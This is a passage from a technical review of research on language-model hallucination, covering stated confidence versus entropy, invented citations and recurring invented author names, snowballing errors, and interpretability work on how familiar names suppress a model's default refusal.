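- true but implausible facts, such as that wombat droppings are cube-shaped
- plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name
- obvious inventions, such as treaties that never existed
- questions nobody can answer, such as when it will rain next Thursday

Stated confidence was highest on the plausible inventions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36 across OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, so trusting the less confident answers would have worked better than trusting the more confident ones. Token entropy was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.757. On five other models, some much larger, the AUROC for entropy was between 0.65 and 0.88.

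The main experiment was small. Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters were each given 200 queries, half of them answerable, for a total of 800 answers. About 76% of these were acceptable, leaving only about 194 bad answers. The paper gives no separate sample size for stated confidence, so it is unclear how many answers the most striking result is based on.

The AUROCs for entropy and stated confidence are also hard to compare. The entropy AUROC measures how well entropy separates answerable queries from unanswerable ones, whether or not the model fabricated an answer. The stated-confidence AUROC is meant to show whether models are more confident when they are right.

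Other studies suggest that stated confidence is usually uninformative rather than reversed. Tan and colleagues tested a related measure, the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.75 even on self-consistent errors, and higher on other errors. But all their questions had real answers, so the reversal could still occur for plausible inventions, which are closer to Tarnbeck's paper.

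Mason and Anand report that fabricated answers generally had higher entropy than correct ones, but fabricated citations had lower entropy than real ones. They suggest that a model can fluently complete a familiar format such as "Smith et al., 2024", whereas recalling a real reference involves uncertainty about its details. If so, low entropy in a detailed reference would not be evidence that the reference is real.

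The evidence for this is thin. Only 25 of the 200 queries concerned fabricated citations, and the list of query types includes no real citations for comparison. The paper's figure captions also conflict: one links plausible fabrications to high entropy, and another links fabricated responses to low entropy. A convincing test would need several hundred real and invented references, matched by journal and year.

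### Familiar subjects and overconfidence

Overconfidence also depends on how well known the subject is. Ni and colleagues compared confidence and accuracy on three sets of questions. Films were the best-known subjects and basketball players the least known, as measured by the number of Wikipedia language editions covering them. The table gives mean confidence, based on token probabilities, followed by accuracy.

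| Questions about | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors of films | 99%, 95% | 91%, 73% | 82%, 43% |
| Performers of songs | 95%, 73% | 80%, 39% | 78%, 26% |
| Birthplaces of basketball players | 79%, 35% | 60%, 13% | 75%, 10% |

GPT-3.5's overconfidence gap was 4 points for films, 21 for songs and 44 for basketball players. The three sets cover different kinds of fact, so popularity may not be the only cause of these differences. But the gap also narrowed within each set as the subjects became more popular, because accuracy rose faster than confidence.

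Ni and colleagues also suggest that a model's familiarity with a subject can raise its confidence even when it does not know the answer. In seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, the subject's popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy.

This comparison is less informative than it looks because each answer is either right or wrong, which limits how strongly accuracy can correlate with anything. GPT-3.5 answered 95% of the film questions correctly, so even if it had failed only on the least popular films, the rank correlation between popularity and accuracy would have been about 0.4. Qwen2's answers about basketball players are better evidence. The player's popularity correlated with confidence at 0.15 but with accuracy at only 0.01, and better recall does not easily explain this small difference.

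A more direct test would use only wrong answers. If a model is more confident in its wrong answers about famous players than in those about obscure ones, successful recall cannot explain the difference.

Popularity can also help identify wrong answers. Ni and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether each answer was right. With token probability alone, its predictions were correct 78.4% of the time. Adding three measures of popularity raised this to 83.7%. The most useful of the three was the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the model's answer.

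### Misleading text and confident errors

Zhou and colleagues asked the three open models each question on its own, with a passage supporting the right answer, and with a passage written by another model to suggest a plausible wrong answer. Each model answered every question 15 times in each condition.

Correct passages raised accuracy and reduced uncertainty. Misleading passages led models to give wrong answers to many questions they had answered correctly before, while the models' uncertainty stayed low or fell. One passage stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US presidential election. Qwen2.5 7B then named him as president and scored the tokens of his name higher than it had scored those of Joe Biden's name without the passage.

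A harmful cue might have a similar effect, but it is only loosely comparable to the misleading passages. Those passages supplied a wrong answer for the models to copy, and the prompt required the models to rely strictly on the sources provided, whereas Tarnbeck's name and a year contain no answer.

The measure of uncertainty is also questionable because it uses the raw scores a model computes before converting them to probabilities. Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the measured uncertainty. Some of the apparent increase in confidence might therefore disappear if the researchers used probabilities instead.

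In models that reason before answering, a cue could also raise confidence by changing the reasoning. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases in a model's own reasoning that predict its confidence. They gave seven models 21,500 multiple-choice questions, added "So, the answer is" to the end of the reasoning, and measured the probability of each option. They then regressed the probability of the chosen option on the phrases in the reasoning. In one model, some phrases containing "wait" or "hmm" were associated with higher confidence, although a person might read them as signs of doubt.

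Ozaki and colleagues tested whether the phrases cause overconfidence by telling the models to avoid five of those linked to high confidence. The ECE fell in six of the seven models (from 0.285 to 0.128 in Phi-4 mini) and stayed the same in the other. The researchers take this as evidence that the phrases influence confidence.

However, telling the models to use the phrases also lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in five of the seven. In Phi-4 mini, the ECE fell to 0.132 while accuracy dropped from 66% to 25%. The overconfidence gap cannot be larger than the ECE, so the model's mean confidence was at most 38%. If the phrases raised confidence, telling the model to use them should not have had this result. Perhaps any added instruction about wording disrupts the reasoning, in which case we can learn little from the experiment about these particular phrases.

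### Asking separately for a reference's authors

Agreement among repeated answers can also help detect invented references. Agrawal and colleagues took the idea from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and compare their accounts. They asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as real if a web search for its exact words returned any results. By this measure, the models invented between 47% and 77% of their titles.

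The researchers then asked the model, in three separate sessions, who had written each work. The same model estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100%, and the researchers averaged these estimates to score the title. A high score suggested that the work was real. For comparison, the researchers asked the model directly whether each work existed. They used three wordings of the question and sampled ten answers to each.

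In GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.88 for the questions about authors and 0.89 for the best of the direct questions. In ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the questions about authors worked better than the direct ones. Combining the two gave the best results in all six models, but the methods were ineffective in the three weakest.

The check can fail when an invented title resembles a real one. For the invented "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", two of the three answers named John W. Tukey, who wrote the real *Exploratory Data Analysis*. If the third answer shared no names with those two, one of the three pairs of answers would match, for a score of 33%. For the invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", all three answers named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The score would be 100%,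 the same as for a real book whose authors the model knew.

In both cases the title acted as a cue, and the model's answers agreed because the title suggested a name. The check is also likely to make the opposite error with obscure papers. Zhong and colleagues found that three newer models could almost never say who wrote papers with up to two citations. If a model's guesses about such a paper vary, the check will mark a real paper as invented.

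*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) interprets the results of this check as suggesting that models contain enough information to avoid inventing references but do not use it when writing them. Naser looked for agreement among the references themselves instead of asking about their authors. References that a model gave in at least two runs of the same prompt were real 88.9% of the time, and those given by at least three of the ten models were real 95.6% of the time. This kind of agreement is probably more common for famous papers, so it would be less useful for confirming that an obscure paper exists.

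Tan and colleagues also found that a second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models seldom make the same ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But a second model may not help when the question suggests the wrong answer, since the similar title could mislead any model that has learnt who wrote *Introduction to Operations Research*.

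A test of cues needs a different version of the check, because asking who wrote a paper is pointless once the question names Tarnbeck. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest asking about the year or venue, but those may be among the cues too. It would be better to ask how many roofs were surveyed, since neither the author nor the journal suggests a particular number. A model that remembers a real paper should give the same number each time. If a model's answers about an invented paper also converge on one number as the experimenter adds cues, they cannot be agreeing because the model remembers the paper.

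## Scoring invented details and tracing where they come from

Adding cues may make an invented answer more detailed, whether or not it makes the model more confident. An experimenter can measure detail by counting the checkable claims in an answer or the completed fields in a reference, or by calculating how much each claim narrows the possibilities. The source of a detail also matters, because a model may have inferred it from the question without recalling anything about the paper.

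### Counting claims and fields

To count claims, the experimenter splits an answer into short statements that someone could check separately. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) give the example of a sentence describing Amelia Earhart as an American aviator born on 24 July 1897. The sentence combines claims about her nationality, profession and date of birth.

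The most detailed reply about Tarnbeck's paper contains four claims: the survey covered 62 roofs, it lasted six years, lichen on north-facing slate grew 2.3 millimetres a year, and lichen on south-facing slate grew 1.4. The faster growth on north-facing roofs follows from the two rates, so it should not count as a fifth claim. The author, year and journal should not count either if the user supplied them. Otherwise, a model that only repeated the question would seem to give more detail at each higher cue level.

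A reference has fields such as authors, title, journal, year, volume, issue, pages and DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper. An experimenter can count the fields a model fills in beyond those given in the question. The wording of a request can change this count. When Zhao, Tang and Qian told models not to claim access to memorised training documents, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's references with a DOI fell by 11.4 percentage points. They think the missing DOIs also moved some real references into the unresolved category, since a DOI is the best evidence that a reference exists.

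An answer's length is a poor substitute for these counts. "Lichen growth depends on many things, including moisture, shade and the age of the roof" is much longer than "Tarnbeck surveyed 62 roofs", but it contains no claim about the paper.

Dividing the number of details by the number of words causes other problems. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) defines a specificity score as the number of names, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and durations in a text, divided by its total words. Consider the sentence "Tarnbeck surveyed 62 roofs over six years and measured growth of 2.3 millimetres a year on north-facing slate against 1.4 on south-facing slate." Only "Tarnbeck" and "six years" belong to the listed categories, so the score is 2/23, or 0.09. The number of roofs and the growth rates add nothing, while the name, which came from the user, accounts for half the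 score. Adding a paragraph of general remarks would also lower the score without removing any invented details.

### How far a claim narrows the possibilities

"Dozens of roofs" and "62 roofs" each count as one claim, but the exact number commits the model to much more. Goren and colleagues therefore score a claim by how strongly it narrows the set of things it could describe. The claim that someone was born in London, for example, reduces the set of all people to those born there. The usual unit is the bit, and one bit halves the possibilities:

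information = log₂(possibilities before / possibilities after)

Suppose a paper is equally likely to have appeared in any of 40 years. Naming the decade leaves 10 possible years, which gives log₂(40/10) = 2 bits. Naming the year leaves one, which gives log₂(40), or about 5.3 bits. An answer that gives both still contains only 5.3 bits, because the year implies the decade. Goren and colleagues remove duplicate claims before adding up the scores, and an experimenter should also remove claims that follow from others.

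The score depends on the assumed range. If any number of roofs from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely, "62 roofs" gives about 10 bits, but if the plausible range is 20 to 100, it gives about 6.3 bits. The experimenter has to fix these ranges in advance and use the same ones at every cue level.

A question can have correct answers at several levels of detail. *InFact* (2025) gives the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, for which the United States, Honolulu and the Kapiolani Medical Center are all correct. According to Goren and colleagues, some earlier studies told raters to prefer more specific answers. A developer who trained a model on such ratings might reward it for exact figures it had only guessed.

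### Details that follow from the cues

A model can infer some details of a reference from cues in the question. Volume 1 of the *Journal of Ecology* appeared in 1913 and volume 102 in 2014. A model that has learnt this sequence can give the right volume for Tarnbeck's paper, even though the paper does not exist. Once the question includes the journal and the year, the volume adds 0 bits of information. Page numbers are much harder to infer, so correct ones are better evidence that a model has memorised a paper.

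Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured accuracy field by field. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 papers and asked for a full reference in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographies. For papers with two authors, they gave both names. The table shows the percentage of correct entries for seven of the nine fields they scored.

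| Field | Highly cited papers | Little-cited papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97.3 | 90.4 | 79.8 |
| Year | 98.7 | 88.3 | 67.0 |
| Journal or conference | 97.4 | 88.0 | 67.0 |
| Volume | 89.8 | 82.5 | 57.2 |
| Issue number | 74.1 | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| Pages | 93.2 | 74.9 | 41.4 |
| DOI | 90.0 | 73.0 | 52.2 |

Overall, 83.6% of the fields were correct, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field. For recent papers, accuracy fell most for page numbers, which are hard to guess, and much less for first authors, whose names the prompt had supplied. When the researchers required all the authors' surnames to match, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

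These results reflect both memory and search, because the models searched the web for 97% of the references. Most of the errors were omissions. The models left 10.1% of the fields blank and fabricated 1.8%, and the remaining errors were values that were partly correct or belonged to a different paper. A test of invented detail therefore has to score blank fields and false ones separately.

Errors often occurred together. When the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was wrong 98% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to models retrieving the wrong paper, but only 14 of the 1,372 faulty references had three or more fields from a different paper. Omissions probably explain why many of these errors occurred together.

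### When a common association displaces a rarer fact

Associations can also displace a fact that a model has learnt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They asked an OLMo model for outstanding female AI scientists, and it named Fei-Fei Li but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the model's training text and none of female ones. Their search must have missed some mentions of women, since the model had evidently learnt about Li.

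To control how often each fact appeared, the researchers gave several models further training on made-up statements. In one set, the questions asked where an event took place, and examples of a common type outnumbered those of a rarer type by 10 to 1 at the least and 100 to 1 at the most. The researchers measured how often a model gave the common answer to questions that called for the rarer one, then divided this by how often it gave the common answer when that was correct. If a model gives the common answer to 40% of the rarer questions and 80% of the common ones, this relative rate is 50%. For Llama 2 7B, the relative rate on location questions rose from 51% at an imbalance of 10 to 1 to 74% at 100 to 1.

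The same group proposed a formula for the effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens and found that the rate rose with the logarithm of the imbalance:

R = α log(P / P₀)

R is the relative rate, P is the number of common examples for each rare one, and α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R. R rose in the same way with model size and with the length of the question relative to the part that distinguishes the rarer fact. The researchers count seven tokens in "A famous singer in North Korea is", and only "singer" rules out a politician, so the relative length is 7. A model they tested answered "Kim Jong Un".

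A formula fitted to random tokens predicted the rates on ordinary-language questions with an average relative error of 8%. The 2024 results fit it less consistently. On location questions, raising the imbalance from 25 to 50 added 8 percentage points for Llama 2 7B, and raising it from 50 to 100 added 7, much as the formula predicts. For GPT-J 6B, the same increases added 12 and 24 points. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because it has no upper limit and a model cannot give the common answer more than 100% of the time.

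Evidence from larger models consists of single examples. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", it named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. They also told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been placed in Schrödinger's box and asked how likely the cat was to be alive when someone opened it. GPT-4o answered 0%, but it answered 50% when they described the box and its contents at greater length, still specifying that the cat was dead.

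This suggests that different cues could have opposite effects for an obscure real paper. Many papers share a journal and a year, so adding them makes the distinctive title a smaller part of the question. An unusual surname would help distinguish the paper, while a famous one might draw the answer towards that author's best-known work. An invented paper has no stored fact to displace, so overshadowing in this sense cannot explain Tarnbeck's growth rates.

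### One invented detail leading to the next

Once a model has written that Tarnbeck surveyed 62 roofs, it predicts the next words partly from that number, so one invented detail can act as a cue for another. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied a strong form of this, in which a model supports an early mistake with claims that it rejects when asked about them separately.

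"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified it. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 was not prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked about their own false claims in separate sessions, GPT-4 rejected 87% and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The correct answer to these checks was "no", so a general tendency to answer "no" could have raised both figures.

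Asking the models to reason step by step before answering eliminated the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained snowballed claims in about 95% of cases. Newer models usually reason before they answer, which probably makes the original mistake less common. But reasoning helps less with invented papers, because a model cannot detect them from general principles.

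Later experiments on longer factual answers have had conflicting results about how much an early error matters. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), researchers changed the opening sentences of biographies, such as by moving Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day, and had the model continue. The error had little effect on the accuracy of what followed. However, a wrong birthday doesn't require any particular claim about Ford's films, so this result may not extend to errors like an invented survey, which leads naturally to invented results.

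*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar experiment with edited openings, in which earlier errors did make later statements less accurate. Longer openings also reduced accuracy when the share of errors stayed the same, though this effect soon levelled off.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared claims that followed a supported claim with claims that followed an unsupported one. In Qwen3 0.6B, 74% of claims were unsupported after a supported claim and about 80% after an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.08. In Qwen3 8B, the rates were 29% and about 50%, a ratio of 1.71. An error therefore raised the risk of another by about 6 percentage points in the smaller model and 21 in the larger one. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but on these figures the larger model made fewer errors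 in both situations.

Difficult facts may also cluster within an answer, which would produce the same pattern without snowballing. To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the probabilities of certain tokens after an error. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. The method keeps the average disagreement between the two models constant, but the stronger model's knowledge may still explain part of the reduction.

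Snowballing could also distort measurements of confidence. An unsupported claim that directly followed another had about 30% lower semantic entropy than the claim that began the run. The later details in an invented answer may therefore look more certain than the first.

An experimenter could test for snowballing by starting the model's answer in two ways, "Tarnbeck surveyed 62 roofs" and "Tarnbeck surveyed some roofs", and counting the details the model adds after each. The question is the same, so any consistent difference must come from the number. Because one detail can lead to another, ten invented claims in one answer are weaker evidence of a cue's effect than one invented claim in each of ten answers.

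### The names that models choose

If a prompt doesn't supply an author's name, a model may make one up, often using one of the same few names. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked Claude, Gemini and GPT models to invent one or more experts, using 30 prompts for each kind of request. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its replies about a single expert, and paired Thorne with Lena Petrova in 37% of its replies about two. Claude Sonnet 4 paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen in 23%. GPT models often used the name Elara Voss but didn't regularly pair her with the same expert.

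The researchers report that these names occur together far more often than chance would predict. This is doubtful for Claude Sonnet 4. Vasquez appeared in 60% of its 30 replies about two experts, and Chen in 30%. If the names were chosen independently, about five replies (18%) would contain both, and seven did. The evidence is stronger for all nine Claude versions combined, with both names in 26 replies when about 13 were expected.

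The prompts asked for fictional people, so these names are not themselves fabricated answers. But some of them appear where readers expect real researchers. Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, issues genuine DOIs for the files people upload. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 Zenodo records that listed one of two nonexistent journals as their source. They searched by journal, not by author, yet the most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers.

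An experimenter should not ask a model to name the invented authors in a test, because models often recognise names they invented. The names a model tends to invent also change between versions. The name Vasquez appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's replies about a single expert but only 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

### Who gets credit for papers that do not exist

In a fabricated reference, each field can look plausible while the combination matches no paper. When Zhao, Tang and Qian inspected fabricated and unresolved references by hand, they found surnames typical of a discipline recombined into false author lists. They also found papers attributed to real journals and conferences that had never published them, and correctly formatted but invalid DOIs. Entity priors would produce these patterns if a topic suggested likely surnames and a likely journal but the model had memorized no paper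 that connected them. The researchers do not report how common each pattern was.

Some titles were close paraphrases of real ones. Under that study's scoring formula, a reference with the right authors, year and venue still scored too low to count as an existing paper if its title was less than 75% similar to the real one. Some unresolved references may therefore be real papers that the model recalled inaccurately.

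A much larger audit by Zhao and colleagues, a different group, shows who receives credit. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, and estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025. By August of that year, invented citations made up 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

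On arXiv, the authors named in invented references were 22% less likely than other cited authors to match a real researcher's profile. Those who did match had more publications and 58% more citations than authors in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. The researchers report this as a relative increase of 7.6%, which implies a rise from about 84% to 91%, and they describe the evidence on gender as suggestive. Invented references also tended to list fewer authors, whereas the models that Zhong and colleagues tested added names to the author lists of single-author papers.

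The preference for prominent researchers would follow if a model without a suitable reference falls back on the names that appear most often in its training data for a field. The audit cannot establish this because the prompts are unknown. Some users may have asked for work by a famous researcher, in which case the prompt supplied the name as a cue. Others may have kept only the references with familiar names.

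The matching method may also have favoured prolific authors. Zhao and colleagues linked a name to a researcher only if the citing paper was close in subject to that researcher's earlier work, and hundreds of papers cover more subjects than a few do. A controlled test could avoid these problems by asking models for references on set topics without naming anyone, keeping every reply, and comparing the credited authors with those who publish on each topic.

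## What happens inside the model when it recognises a name

If a famous name makes a model more willing to answer, the model's internal calculations should change when the name appears in the question. Researchers can record these calculations in open models, and developers can record them in their own closed ones. Several groups have found signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and some have altered those signals to see whether the model declines to answer or invents one.

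### Hidden states, probes, features and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that holds what the model has computed so far about that token and the text before it. Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt is especially useful to researchers, because the model uses it to compute the first token of its answer.

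A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's hidden states to predict something, such as whether a name belongs to a real person. It usually multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe predicts well for names it was not fitted to, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may not use it.

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret because each is used in many unrelated calculations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the hidden state as a sum of a few items, called features, from a list of many thousands. One feature might be active mainly in text about basketball, and another in apologies. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it, so the labels are interpretations.

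Steering tests whether a signal affects what a model does. Researchers choose a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, and add a multiple of it while the model is running:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × direction

The direction may come from a feature or a probe, and α sets the strength of the push. A strong push in any direction can disrupt a model, so careful researchers also test random directions of the same size.

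### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals of familiarity in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested the models on facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

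They then measured how often each feature was active on the last token of a name. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would have a separation score of 0.85. To find features that were not specific to one subject, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", the made-up film "20 Angry Men" and a made-up basketball player, Wilson Brown.

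The chat version of Gemma 2 declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown. When the researchers raised the known-name feature and asked the same question again, the model invented an answer, so the change in the hidden state must have caused the fabrication.

The known-name feature had a weaker effect overall than the Wilson Brown example suggests. Raising it on 100 questions about unknown names reduced refusals only slightly. The unknown-name feature had a larger effect. Raising it made the 2B model decline almost every time, although it had previously answered many of the questions, and suppressing it greatly reduced refusals. The increases were about twice as large as the hidden states themselves, so they show that the features can control refusal, but not how much they do so at their normal strength. The effects were smaller in the 9B version of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

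The same features affected recall. Models retrieve facts about a name partly through attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another. Ferrando and colleagues found that the heads that extract facts drew more heavily on known names than on unknown ones. Raising the unknown-name feature weakened this process even for known names, and raising the known-name feature strengthened it. A familiarity signal might therefore help a model recall stored facts about a name, but also lead it to answer when it has none.

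### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates Haiku's calculations with 30 million features, then mapped which features activate or inhibit others on a particular prompt. They checked the maps by changing the features in Haiku itself.

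The researchers tested Haiku with a name it did not recognise, Michael Batkin. When they gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

The map for the chat prompt suggests that refusal is the default. Some features are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, and these activate a group of "can't answer" features, which lead to the apology. The name Batkin also activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. Features related to sport make the model more likely to name a sport, but their effect is weaker here.

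If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features behind the default refusal, so Haiku answers "Basketball". Because the model declines unless something it recognises switches the refusal off, it does not have to detect that it lacks an answer to decline.

Most of the interventions fitted this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave words such as "Underspecified" instead of a sport. However, activating the "unknown name" features did not make it decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded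 that they had found only part of the mechanism.

In the case closest to a question about Tarnbeck, the researchers asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher in their own group, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

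The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson. Activating them made Haiku invent a paper, and stronger activation had a stronger effect. Several of the same features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, and that this switched off its refusal even though it did not know the answer. This is plausible, but inhibiting the features involved in this recognition also disrupted the answer about Michael Jordan, which Haiku did know. The intervention shows that Haiku needs these features to answer, but it does not show that their activity for Karpathy was a mistake. The comparison also involves only two researchers, and the study presents selected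 successes from a method that gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the group tried.

Haiku's mistake still illustrates how a famous name could affect an answer in two ways that an unknown name would not. Recognising Karpathy may have led Haiku to answer at all, and his association with deep learning made one particular paper a likely guess.

### Citation counts in the hidden state

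Zhong and colleagues found that models make fewer errors about who wrote highly cited papers. They also looked for a sign of a paper's prevalence inside two open models, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B. For the same 9,108 papers, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and fitted a probe to predict the logarithm of each paper's citation count from that state.

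The probe accounted for 62% of the variation in citation counts with Qwen and 59% with Mistral (R² of 0.615 and 0.585). A formula using the field, year, number of authors and title length accounted for only 4%, and one using the words of the title for 13%. After the researchers removed everything the title could predict, the hidden states still accounted for about half of the remaining variation. When they shuffled the citation counts among the papers, the probe predicted nothing. The models had evidently learnt something about how prominent individual papers are, not only which topics attract citations.

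Zhong and colleagues estimated that this signal also accounted for 67% of the link between citations and error in Qwen and 52% in Mistral. If error were 10 points lower for a paper at the 75th percentile of citations than for one at the 25th, an estimate of 67% would mean that 6.7 of those points were associated with the difference in the decoded signal. The other 3.3 points would remain between papers with the same signal.

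This does not show that the models use the signal. Citation count is an imperfect measure of how often a paper appears in training text, and the hidden state may reflect that frequency more accurately. If so, the signal would statistically account for much of the link even if it had no influence on the answer.

The steering experiment tests this more directly. For each model, the researchers selected 50 papers whose authors the model normally named correctly, then pushed its hidden state away from its average for correctly attributed papers.

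| | Qwen3 32B | Mistral Small 3.2 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Error with no push | 10% | 36% |
| Error with random pushes | 30–48% | 48–52% |
| Error when pushed away from correctly attributed papers | 70% | 82% |
| Error when pushed along the citation probe's direction | 58% | 64% |

The targeted pushes raised the error more than the random ones did, though in Qwen a random push alone could account for more than half of the increase. Mistral's error of 36% without any push is also odd, because it was supposed to get these papers right.

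Steering in the opposite direction did not help the models name authors they had previously missed. This is expected if the signal represents familiarity, because making an obscure paper seem familiar cannot supply its authors' names. Even without steering, familiarity did not guarantee recall. The tenth of papers that Qwen's hidden states marked as most prevalent averaged 2,394 citations, yet Qwen's error on them was still 84%.

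### Why recognising a name is not knowing the fact

A name can be common in training text while a particular fact about the person is rare, as with Santa Anna's vice-presidency. A model should therefore learn to recognise a name earlier in training, and with less of its capacity, than it learns to answer questions about the person reliably.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each type had 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names. The prompt asked the model to say in one sentence who or what the name referred to. A probe at the last token of the prompt separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 for nearly every combination of model and type.

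Brzezinka compared famous athletes with obscure real ones to check whether invented names are easy to spot just because they look unusual. A simpler measure, the concentration of the model's activity, still separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. It separated obscure athletes from invented ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, so the form of the names probably had some influence, but too little to explain the main result.

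Each model described every athlete five times, and another language model graded the accuracy of the answers about the famous ones. The table counts an athlete as correctly described if all five answers met a lenient standard, which allowed omissions but not invented achievements.

| Bielik model | AUROC, famous or invented athlete | Famous athletes described correctly | AUROC, right or wrong about a famous athlete | The same with shuffled labels |
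|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 6 of 42 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 16 of 42 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 24 of 42 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 33 of 42 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The smallest model recognised famous athletes about as well as the largest did, but it usually got something wrong about them. In one error, a Bielik model credited the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. A probe for familiarity would not detect this error, because Lewandowski is very well known.

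The last two columns show that the hidden states revealed little about whether an answer was right. With so few athletes and dozens of layers to choose from, a probe can seem to find a pattern by chance. Two of the four probes did worse than a probe fitted to randomly shuffled labels. The result for the 11B model looks better, but that model gave wrong answers about only nine athletes, and Brzezinka calls the result suggestive.

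Agreement among the five answers did predict errors, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The study contrasts this with the failure of the familiarity signal, but the comparison is uneven because the agreement test covered all 126 athletes, including the 84 obscure and invented ones, about whom the models could hardly have been right. Familiarity might also have predicted errors well if tested on the same athletes.

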